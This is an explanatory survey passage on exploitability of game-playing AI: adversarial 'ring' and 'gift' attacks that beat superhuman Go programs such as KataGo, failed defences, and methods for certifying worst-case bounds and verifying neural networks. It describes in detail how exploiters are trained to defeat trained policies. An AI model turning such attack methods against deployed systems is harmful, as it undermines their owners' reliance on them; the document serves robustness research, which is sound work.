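Rudolph and colleagues observe that policy gradient methods such as PPO already combine these ingredients. These methods reward winning, encourage spread-out probabilities and limit the size of each update. The researchers suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons partly because nobody had tuned it well, and in particular because its usual entropy bonus is too small for games with hidden information.

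The researchers tested this with about 7,000 training runs on the five games that their exploitability programs cover: liar's dice, and two hidden-move versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex. They compared three policy gradient methods with PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, and regularised Nash dynamics. They ran each algorithm with 50 random combinations of settings per game, then reran the best five with ten new seeds so that a lucky first run could not decide the result.

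The three policy gradient methods were the least exploitable overall, and about equally so. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in three of the four hidden-move games. In the fourth, a version of Hex in which the player who moves first can always win, it found an equilibrium with some random seeds but not others. The figures come from exact best responses, so no method scored well because of a weak exploiter.

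Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original 2017 version of PSRO, without the later improvements. They stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving at that point. This limit probably hurts PSRO most, because it has to divide its steps among many separate policies.

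By contrast, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek found that in three games of pursuit and pushing with continuous movement, PSRO policies lost less to newly trained exploiters than independently learned policies did. But the independent learners used DDPG, which learns a single action for each situation and so cannot randomise. Rudolph and colleagues' argument depends on policies that randomise and on a reward for doing so, and those tests had neither. In Street Fighter II, where the independent learners used PPO, they did about as well against new exploiters as PSRO and the league did.

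## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to defend them

People could beat the Street Fighter II policies with simple tactics, so an exploiter's success against them proves little about strong programs. The first work on adversarial policies, meaning exploiters that beat a trained policy without playing well themselves, had the same limitation. In 2019 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such exploiters against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle or kick a ball at a goal. The exploiters could often win by making a robot change its movements slightly. But the robots were worse at these tasks than people, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that their limited skill might have explained their weakness. Go programs were a better test because the strongest ones outplay every professional.

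### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. With one visit, KataGo plays its network's suggestion and is about as good as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human.

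In a game, the exploiter could only place a stone or pass, like any player. During training, it could also query a frozen copy of KataGo's network about any position, but it could not read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads or buys a program has at least this much access.

The exploiter's search uses this access much as approximate best response does, the method with which Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65 per cent of games at 800 visits. It plans the exploiter's moves and samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. These predictions take little compute but are imperfect, because they leave out the search that KataGo does before it moves. A second version runs KataGo's whole search for each reply, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits. Most of the results come from the first version, with 600 visits per move.

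An untrained network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the exploiter against an early version of KataGo, which was available because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history. Whenever the exploiter won often enough, they moved it to a later version. Once it reached that threshold against the latest version, they increased KataGo's search visits per move.

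The first exploit relied on a detail of the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo trained under give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The exploiter left a few stones in KataGo's area, and when KataGo passed without removing them, the exploiter passed too and won on points. It won this way in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

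The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was about as strong as before. When they ran the whole attack again on the patched version, they found a very different exploit. The table gives the new exploiter's results against KataGo with the patch removed.

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
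|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It never trained against KataGo using more than 131,072 visits. The last two rows rest on 50 games each, so the 72 per cent figure has a margin of about 12 points either way. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps KataGo, but making it safe would take more than anyone could practically use.

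KataGo at 4,096 visits is nearly as exploitable as a player who resigns every game. The compute used to train the exploiter and the way it wins are more informative than exploitability alone.

### The ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both. Players spend much of a game judging which groups are safe and which cannot be saved.

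*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attack unfolds:

1. The exploiter places a small group that KataGo surrounds.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The exploiter surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo neglects several chances to save the ring, and the exploiter captures it.

The ring is large, so losing it decides the game. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, though a person would see the danger much earlier.

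KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. As a rule of thumb, players tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent holds. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false. The rule fails for groups that loop back on themselves, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. Beginners also misjudge these groups, but they usually understand the mistake after one explanation. Wu thinks the network relies on patterns that are right for ordinary groups, and that self-play produces too few such loops for it to learn the exceptions.

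Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared its internal values on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The values were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few groups of them differed sharply in the 26th. A later version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the old one in much the same places.

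### Beating programs the exploiter never met

The exploiter also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low, but the exploiter loses to amateurs, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponents'.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, did much better with the same idea. He studied the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. On a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela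 Zero and Sai.

Pelrine needed the exploiter to discover the weakness. People had been studying and playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found it. Once the attack was public, it worked without the exploiter or KataGo's network, and against programs that nobody had attacked by machine.

### Novice, exploiter, champion

The exploiter is weak at ordinary Go, so the results form a cycle. Amateurs beat the exploiter, the exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs and professionals. Wang and colleagues put the exploiter on a public server for a month, and novices there beat it too.

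The evidence that KataGo outplays professionals is strong. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo early in its training. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers thought this necessary because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He also had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The newspaper describes the deciding game as a steady contest over territory, with none of the fighting that a ring attack involves.

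Wang and colleagues present their cycle as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that cycles become rare as players approach the top level of skill. For example, suppose that KataGo always beats a professional and a novice, the professional always beats the novice, and both people always beat the exploiter, which always beats KataGo. Without the exploiter, Nash clustering puts each player in a separate cluster, in the order KataGo, professional, novice. With the exploiter, the Nash equilibrium gives equal weight to KataGo, the professional and the exploiter, so the top cluster grows from one player to three and includes the exploiter even though it loses to the novice, who is alone in the cluster below.

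The hypothesis does not rule out such a cycle, because the argument for a narrow tip covers only perfect play. Its prediction that cycles should be rare among strong players also does not apply here, because the exploiter is weak by any ordinary rating.

The last point saves the spinning top hypothesis but makes it less useful. The hypothesis was appealing in practice because it implied that large differences in strength still decide the result, so a very strong policy need only worry about opponents of similar strength. The exploiter breaks that rule about as badly as anything could. Czarnecki and colleagues' sample of Go programs included no exploiter trained to beat the strongest of them. The hypothesis may well describe the players a policy happens to meet, but it offers little assurance against an opponent built to beat that policy.

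### Hand-made positions

KataGo's developers reacted quickly. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games (one in 1,250) from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This was enough to stop the original exploiter, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then gave the exploiter another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the defended networks. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still won with rings of a slightly different form.

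Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, then tested three defences more thoroughly. By their standards, a robust program should avoid losing blunders that a person would not make, take a great deal of compute to exploit, and correct any remaining weaknesses when given extra search during play. The table gives the results of newly trained exploiters against each defence.

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits | Exploiter's win rate |
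|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, ninth exploiter in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separate exploiter | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separate exploiter | 4,096 | 4% |
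| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows concern KataGo's own defence. By then its developers had added more positions as players found new kinds of ring, and a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games started from these positions. The December 2023 network still lost to a ring attack in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the exploiter's win rate fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits.

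Tseng and colleagues found the new gift attack by starting an exploiter from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It trained with 6 per cent as much compute as the defender. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's account for general readers, explains the steps. The exploiter arranges the stones so that KataGo plays a move that gives away two of its own stones, and then captures them. KataGo tries to take a stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The exploiter uses the delay to bring a dead group back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule makes illegal. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

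In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May another ring exploiter, which built larger and more oblong rings than before, was beating the new network in more than half of its games at 65,536 visits. Retraining the original exploiter against the defended program had taken 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

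Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has thought to include. The second defence generated new attacks automatically. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo and the original ring exploiter. They trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the new KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its ability to play ordinary Go.

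Each new KataGo soon beat the exploiter it had trained against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It generally beat the earlier exploiters too, because its training data included games from all previous rounds. The process therefore did not cycle like the rock-paper-scissors learner that responds only to its latest opponent. But each new exploiter found another kind of ring that the latest KataGo misjudged. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, in ways that make little difference to a human defender.

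The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did poorly against the versions of KataGo they attacked, so a developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have wrongly reported a successful defense. The ninth exploiter, which trained for longer, beat all of the versions, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training and that the versions they failed against were no safer than the last one.

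The ninth exploiter built on the training of the previous eight, and its total training used 26 per cent as much compute as the final defender's. To imitate an outside attacker, the researchers also trained an exploiter that had never played against any of the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with under 5 per cent of the defender's compute. At 256 visits, it was winning over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter had reached that rate against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won at most 4 per cent, and a second separate exploiter also failed when the defender searched deeply.

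### A different kind of network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to ring attacks probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its value for a point on the board mainly from nearby points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails when the group is a large loop. A transformer might not have this problem, because every point can draw on every other point in a single step.

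Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of its three games against professionals. After further training against the transformer, the original exploiter won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Before that training, the exploiter had won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits, and the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against its own style has no incentive to explore rings.

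*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with a network that combines convolution and a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe it as stronger than a convolutional network of similar size and better at handling a set of ring positions from the original attack, though still vulnerable to them. Those positions came from an exploiter trained against another program. KataGo's first defence also did very well against an old exploiter, but lost once that exploiter had trained further.

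### The case for the defenders

One objection is that the researchers gave themselves an unrealistic advantage. Their exploiters could query a frozen copy of the defender without limit, while a real opponent might get only a few games against a private program that its owner keeps updating. Some of the evidence supports this objection. An exploiter trained against a very early version of KataGo did badly against later versions, so an update can defeat an attack. The exploiter's win rates were also low against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which shows how much weaker it was when it could not query its opponent.

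Pelrine's games are the best answer to this objection. The people who ran the bot he beat had no connection with the research and gave him no access to its network. An attacker can find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one that shares it, and the ring attack worked on almost every strong program that anyone tried. For the same reason, choosing at random among several of these programs before each game would give an owner little protection. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a defence in which the program updates itself while an opponent is still learning to beat it.

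A second objection is that the weakness is narrow. Rings rarely arise in ordinary games, and most users care more about the millions of positions KataGo judges superbly than the few it gets wrong. That is a good reason to keep using KataGo to study Go, but it doesn't help a player facing an opponent with something to gain, because the opponent decides whether to start a ring. The gift attack also shows that rings were not the only weakness.

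The strongest point in favour of the defences is that they increased the compute needed for an attack. Against the undefended KataGo, 2,223 GPU-days of training produced a win rate above 95 per cent at 4,096 visits, whereas a total of about 3,378 GPU-days produced a win rate of 47 per cent against the May 2023 version. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed exploiter takes little compute, and that the attacks in their nine rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defences. A developer with a faster way of generating attacks could therefore train against many more of them.

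This is a real gain, but its value depends on how much computing power the attacker has, and the successful attacks used a small share of what the defender had used in training. None of the three defences met the researchers' first standard, because all the defended programs made blunders that people avoid. Pelrine could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

Both teams suggest trying population methods such as PSRO, or methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. Population methods could plausibly work, because a league that rewarded exploiters might discover rings on its own, though the Street Fighter results give some reason for caution.

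### Go programs in 2026

In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He attributed this to the many extra examples in its training data. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions. Examples can't cover every case, because rings vary in size, the eyes they contain, the number of empty points around them and the groups they are fighting.

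In the summer of 2026 KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they play much more strongly at the same number of visits and misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' results with their own transformer suggest that changing the architecture will not remove the weakness on its own. But their network had only 16 layers and less than 4 per cent of the training compute of the KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would do better. Stronger play against ordinary opponents does not show whether the weakness remains. Testing that would require training new exploiters against the new networks, at high visits and with a budget at least as large as those of the exploiters that beat the earlier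 defences.

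## What can be proved about a policy's worst case

Attacking a policy gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), on games with thousands of agents, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, both describe their trained opponents' winnings as lower bounds.

An upper bound on a policy's exploitability needs a certificate, which is evidence that someone else can check and that covers every opponent in a stated class, including those nobody has built.

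### Checking only part of the game tree

The exact best-response calculation for limit hold'em proves a policy's worst case by brute force. Cepheus's figure of 0.986 mbb/g is a lower bound on its worst-case loss because some opponent wins that much, and an upper bound because the calculation considered every opponent the rules allow. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that a checker can sometimes skip most of the game tree.

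Suppose a checker has found that an opponent can win 0.25 from a policy in the explored part of a game. If the rules allow no payoff above 0.2 in an unexplored branch, entering that branch cannot help the opponent, and the checker can leave it alone. Chess programs skip lines of play for the same reason. Zhang and Sandholm's method builds on this idea:

1. Start with only the opening position and the smallest and largest payoffs that the rules allow.
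2. Solve the explored part of the game twice, once as if every unexplored position paid player 1 the smallest possible amount and once as if it paid the largest.
3. Give each player the policy from the version that is worse for that player. The difference between the two solutions' values is a limit on the two players' combined exploitability.
4. If the difference is too large, explore the positions that the players would reach if both were optimistic, and repeat.

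Anyone can then check the result in time proportional to the explored part of the game. The table shows how much of each game the method explored to find policies with zero exploitability, and how much of that the finished certificate needed.

| Game | Positions | Explored | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, second player sees the first player's bid | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
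| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc poker doesn't limit the number of raises, so the full game is infinite. The table counts only positions with at most 12 raises in a row, and the search never needed to go beyond that.

Hidden information makes certificates larger, and in some games they cannot be small. Zhang and Sandholm's example is many rounds of matching pennies in which only one player learns, after each round, what the opponent played. Good play requires both players to randomise in every round, so almost every line of play can occur, and any useful certificate has to contain nearly the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that finding the smallest certificate is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists. Even getting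 within a modest factor of the smallest size is NP-hard.

The method also chooses the policies it certifies. Zhang and Sandholm left open the problem of finding a small certificate for a policy that someone else has already trained.

### Why low regret gives a near-equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimisation has its own guarantee, with a short proof. Two players play a zero-sum game for many rounds, changing their policies as they go. Let U be player 1's average payoff over those rounds, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average policies. Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses policy y.

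Player 1's average regret is the amount by which the best fixed policy would have beaten U. Facing player 2's policies one after another gives the same average as facing their mixture ȳ, so:

player 1's regret = (largest u(x, ȳ) over all x) − U

Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be small, so:

player 2's regret = U − (smallest u(x̄, y) over all y)

Adding the two lines cancels U and leaves the best result anyone could get against ȳ minus the worst result anyone could inflict on x̄, which is NashConv for the pair of average policies. If each player's average regret is at most ε, then NashConv and the exploitability of each average policy are at most 2ε.

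Four rounds of rock-paper-scissors illustrate the sum. Player 1 throws rock, paper, paper and scissors, while player 2 throws rock, rock, paper and scissors. Player 1 wins one round and ties three, so U is 0.25. Player 2's average policy is the biased one that throws rock half the time. Player 1's best fixed throw, paper, would also have earned 0.25, so player 1 has no regret. Player 2 earned −0.25 and would have earned 0.25 by always throwing scissors, so its regret is 0.5. The two regrets add up to 0.5, which equals NashConv because each average policy loses 0.25 to its best response.

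CFR tracks regret separately at each decision point. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that a player's overall regret stays small if the regrets at these points do. This result requires that players never forget what they have seen and done. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) notes that the guarantee does not hold in general without this condition, which some poker abstractions violate to save memory.

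The proof also assumes that both players update at the same time. CFR+, the variant that solved limit hold'em, updates them one after the other, and its published proof of correctness did not account for the difference. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018) pointed out the error with an example. Each player picks 0 or 1, and player 1 wins a point if both pick 1. Both players alternate between 0 and 1, and player 2's regret is measured against player 1's next move instead of the current one. Both regrets are zero after any even number of rounds, but each player's average policy picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, and NashConv is 0.5.

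*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repaired the proof. With alternating updates, the bound must also include the average amount by which player 1's updates worsen its result against player 2's current policy. In the example, every second update lowers player 1's result by a full point, which accounts for the missing 0.5. The paper also proved that updates in CFR and CFR+ never worsen the result, so the original bound holds for those algorithms.

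The error does not affect the result for Cepheus, which rests on an exact best-response calculation rather than this theorem. A check on the finished policy is valid no matter how the policy was trained, even if the theory behind the training is wrong.

### Limits that hold in every state

A checker can also prove a limit without finding the best response. Fix the policy under test, and suppose for now that the opponent can see the complete state of the game. Write W(s) for a proposed limit on what an opponent can still win from state s. The limit is correct if W is at least 0 when the game ends and the following holds for every state s and every action a that the opponent could take there:

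W(s) ≥ (what the opponent wins at once by playing a) + (average W of the next state)

This is a Bellman inequality. It is enough to make W correct in every state, because W is correct at the end of the game and we can work backwards from there. If W is correct for every state that can follow s, the right-hand side is at least as much as the opponent can win by playing a. W(s) is at least as large as the right-hand side for every a, so W is correct at s too.

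For the biased rock-paper-scissors policy with n rounds left to play, the limit 0.25 × n passes the test, because no move earns more than 0.25 in a round. The limit 0.3 × n also passes, so it is valid but loose. The limit 0.2 × n fails, because paper earns 0.25 now and leaves 0.2 × (n − 1) for later, which adds up to more than 0.2 × n.

W can come from anywhere, including a neural network, because only the inequality has to be checked, but it has to hold in every state. If it fails by up to δ at each step, the opponent may win an extra δ per step. An error of 0.01 per move over a game of 1,000 moves adds 10 to the limit, which makes the limit useless if the final result is between −1 and 1. Checking a random sample of states isn't enough, because the opponent will steer towards the states where W is wrong. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances badly violates the inequality in ring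 positions.

Most opponents cannot see the complete state. A checker can define W on what the opponent knows, but it must then cover every possible set of beliefs about the hidden part. Assuming that the opponent sees everything takes less computation. A fully informed opponent can ignore the extra information, so its best result is at least as good as that of an opponent who sees less, and a limit proved for the first also holds for the second.

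Letting the opponent see hidden information makes the limit looser. Against the biased rock-paper-scissors policy, an opponent who sees each move first wins every round, so the limit is 1 although the true exploitability is 0.25. The limit is also 1 for uniform play, whose true exploitability is 0. In the three-card poker game, a responder with the queen who can see the bettor's card wins an average of 0.125 chips per hand, whereas the best response without seeing it loses an average of 0.25. Letting the responder peek is a mistake in an exact calculation, but it is acceptable in a certificate because it can only overestimate exploitability.

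How loose this limit is depends on the game. It is nearly useless in poker, because bluffing has no value against an opponent who sees the cards. It can be quite tight in a chase where both sides have good radar.

### What a number of games can prove

Suppose a policy plays 1,000 independent games against one opponent and loses none. If its true loss rate were 0.3 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the loss rate against this opponent is below about 0.3 per cent. Ten thousand games without a loss would lower the limit to 0.03 per cent. Neither result applies to a different opponent, and KataGo could have passed this test against a professional while still being vulnerable to the ring attack.

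A tester can cover a list of opponents by filling in a table of results. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n games differs from its true value by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2 × e^(−0.00125n). To be 95 per cent confident that all 100 entries of a table are within 0.05, the tester can limit each entry's chance of failure to 0.05/100, which takes about 6,600 games per entry, or 660,000 in total.

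A longer list needs only slightly more games per entry, about 10,300 for a table with 10,000 entries, but halving the error takes four times as many. Balduzzi and colleagues' result implies that if a table is accurate to 0.05, its equilibrium mixture loses at most 0.05 on average to any listed policy. The table gives no guarantee about policies outside the list.

Sampling can still give a limit that holds for every opponent if it is used to learn the game instead of the opponents. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, assumed a simulator that can only play a game from the beginning, as is common for war games. Each game adds the positions it passes through to a partial tree. Wherever chance acts, the method adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks with more visits. Unexplored positions get the smallest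 and largest payoffs that the simulator allows, as in the exact version. The resulting limit holds with high probability.

They tested this on 4-card Goofspiel, with 54,421 positions, and on 13-rank limit Leduc, with 166,366. In both, the method gave a tighter provable limit than the payoff range alone, after fewer games than there were positions. They also proved that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better. After t games the error cannot shrink faster than the square root of log(t)/t, so a limit ten times tighter takes more than 100 times as many games. The difficulty appears even in a choice between a guaranteed half point and a coin that pays one point with a probability very close to a half, because it takes many tosses to tell which is better.

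*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) estimates exploitability using only records of past games. Its bound depends on the largest error the records allow when comparing any policies from a stated class. Any claim based on the bound therefore has to name the class, and a richer class is harder to cover with the same records.

### Pursuit and evasion

In a chase between two aircraft, positions change continuously and there is no tree to search. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed the theory of such games, called differential games, in the 1950s. The theory again centers on a function that gives the value of every state. This function must satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, a continuous-time version of Bellman's equation.

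In the simplest chase, both sides can turn instantly. Suppose the pursuer flies at 300 metres per second and the evader at 200, and the pursuer wins if it gets within 50 metres in the next 10 seconds. If both play perfectly, the evader flies straight away and the gap closes by 100 metres each second. The pursuer can therefore force a capture from any distance up to 50 + 10 × 100 = 1,050 metres. Engineers call these starting states the backward reachable set. An evader that starts outside this set and plays correctly is safe from every pursuer that obeys the speed limit, including one that makes feints.

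The same calculation can test a policy if that side's policy is held fixed. An evader that always flees at 150 metres per second can be caught from as far away as 1,550 metres, which is 500 metres farther than a perfect evader. This gap is analogous to exploitability. The result also depends on the pursuer's assumed speed limit, since a pursuer that can reach 350 metres per second catches even a perfect evader from 1,550 metres.

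Real aircraft cannot turn instantly, so engineers usually solve the equation numerically on a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, each added variable multiplies the memory needed by 50. At four bytes per point, a grid takes half a megabyte for three variables, about 62 gigabytes for six and nearly eight petabytes for nine. Two aircraft at constant speed in a horizontal plane need three variables, two for their relative position and one for their relative heading. In three dimensions, the relative position and the two velocities need nine, and fuel, sensors or a second missile would add more. About six variables is the practical limit for general grid methods.

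In 2020 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin got further with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately, in examples with nine and ten variables. The network's error is unknown between the points checked in training, so its answer is an estimate, not a proof. Later work restores a guarantee by testing many random starting states and adding a safety margin, but the guarantee covers only most states, and a clever opponent may be able to reach the others.

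These methods normally assume that both sides see the full state. Many also let the opponent react instantly to the other side's controls, a cautious simplification like letting a card player see hidden cards.

### Verifying a neural network

A learned policy is usually a neural network, and tools can now prove statements about how a network behaves on every input in a given region. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions and advises them to turn. Its original rules filled a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

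Guy Katz and colleagues tested these networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. One statement they checked was that the system never prefers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They proved several such statements for every input in the relevant range. They also found an input that broke another rule, and millions of simulated encounters could easily have missed that input.

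Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units pass their numbers on, the network is linear. There are up to 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one, so the checker first calculates rough bounds and then splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Each output is at most 1, so the rough limit on the sum is 2. If the checker considers positive and negative x separately, it finds that one unit outputs zero in each case, so the true limit is 1. If a safety rule requires the sum to stay below 1.5, the checker needs one split to prove that the rule holds. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the number of splits can grow very quickly as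 networks get larger.

Newer tools handle much larger networks. Their annual competition in 2022 included an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters. But the proofs about such networks cover tiny changes to a single image. Networks that can be verified over a whole range of situations, such as every encounter an aircraft could have, are still far smaller. Most tools also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this rounding to construct inputs that fooled verified networks.

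Proving that each decision is reasonable does not prove that a sequence of them ends well. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer analysed whole sequences of decisions by networks modelled on the ACAS X family. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used verification tools to find all the advice that a network could give within each cell. From that they worked out every cell that the two aircraft could reach next, given limits on how sharply they could manoeuvre. They proved some of the networks safe, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the limits on the aircraft's motion. The proofs hold whether the other pilot is hostile or careless, provided that the aircraft stay within the assumed limits.

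### How hard the general problem is

If the opponent sees the full state, the time needed to find a best response to a fixed policy grows modestly with the number of states. If some information is hidden, the opponent has to plan from everything it has observed. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers believe the time required grows exponentially in the worst case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem can be undecidable when the game has no fixed end, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a given chance of success.

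The policy's memory counts as hidden information. A network with memory of earlier moves may respond differently to the same position, and the opponent has to infer how it will respond.

A policy's worst case is even harder to compute against several opponents who each see something different and cannot communicate. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for even two such opponents requires exponential time in general. A checker can instead treat them as one opponent who sees everything that any of them sees, which gives a valid but looser bound on the worst case.

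These results are consistent with poker, where one pass over the game tree is enough, because they measure the size of the problem differently. The tree lists every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Limit hold'em was feasible because its hands are short and its bets are fixed. The hardness results also concern the hardest games of each kind, so they don't rule out an easy proof for a particular game with a helpful structure.

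### Policies copied from experts

Many learned policies start by imitating experts, as AlphaStar did. Even an accurate copy of an expert who plays an equilibrium is not guaranteed to be nearly unexploitable. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-state game. Player 2 chooses between a harmless state and one where the players play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. An expert in player 2's seat always chooses the harmless state, so the other never appears in the records. A learner in player 1's seat can copy every recorded move and still not learn how to play in the matching-pennies state.

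With invented numbers, suppose player 1 wins 3 if the pennies match and loses 1 if they don't. An expert would choose at random, which guarantees player 1 an average of 1, so entering that state is a mistake for player 2. But if the learner, as player 1, always chooses heads, player 2 can enter, choose tails and win 1 every time.

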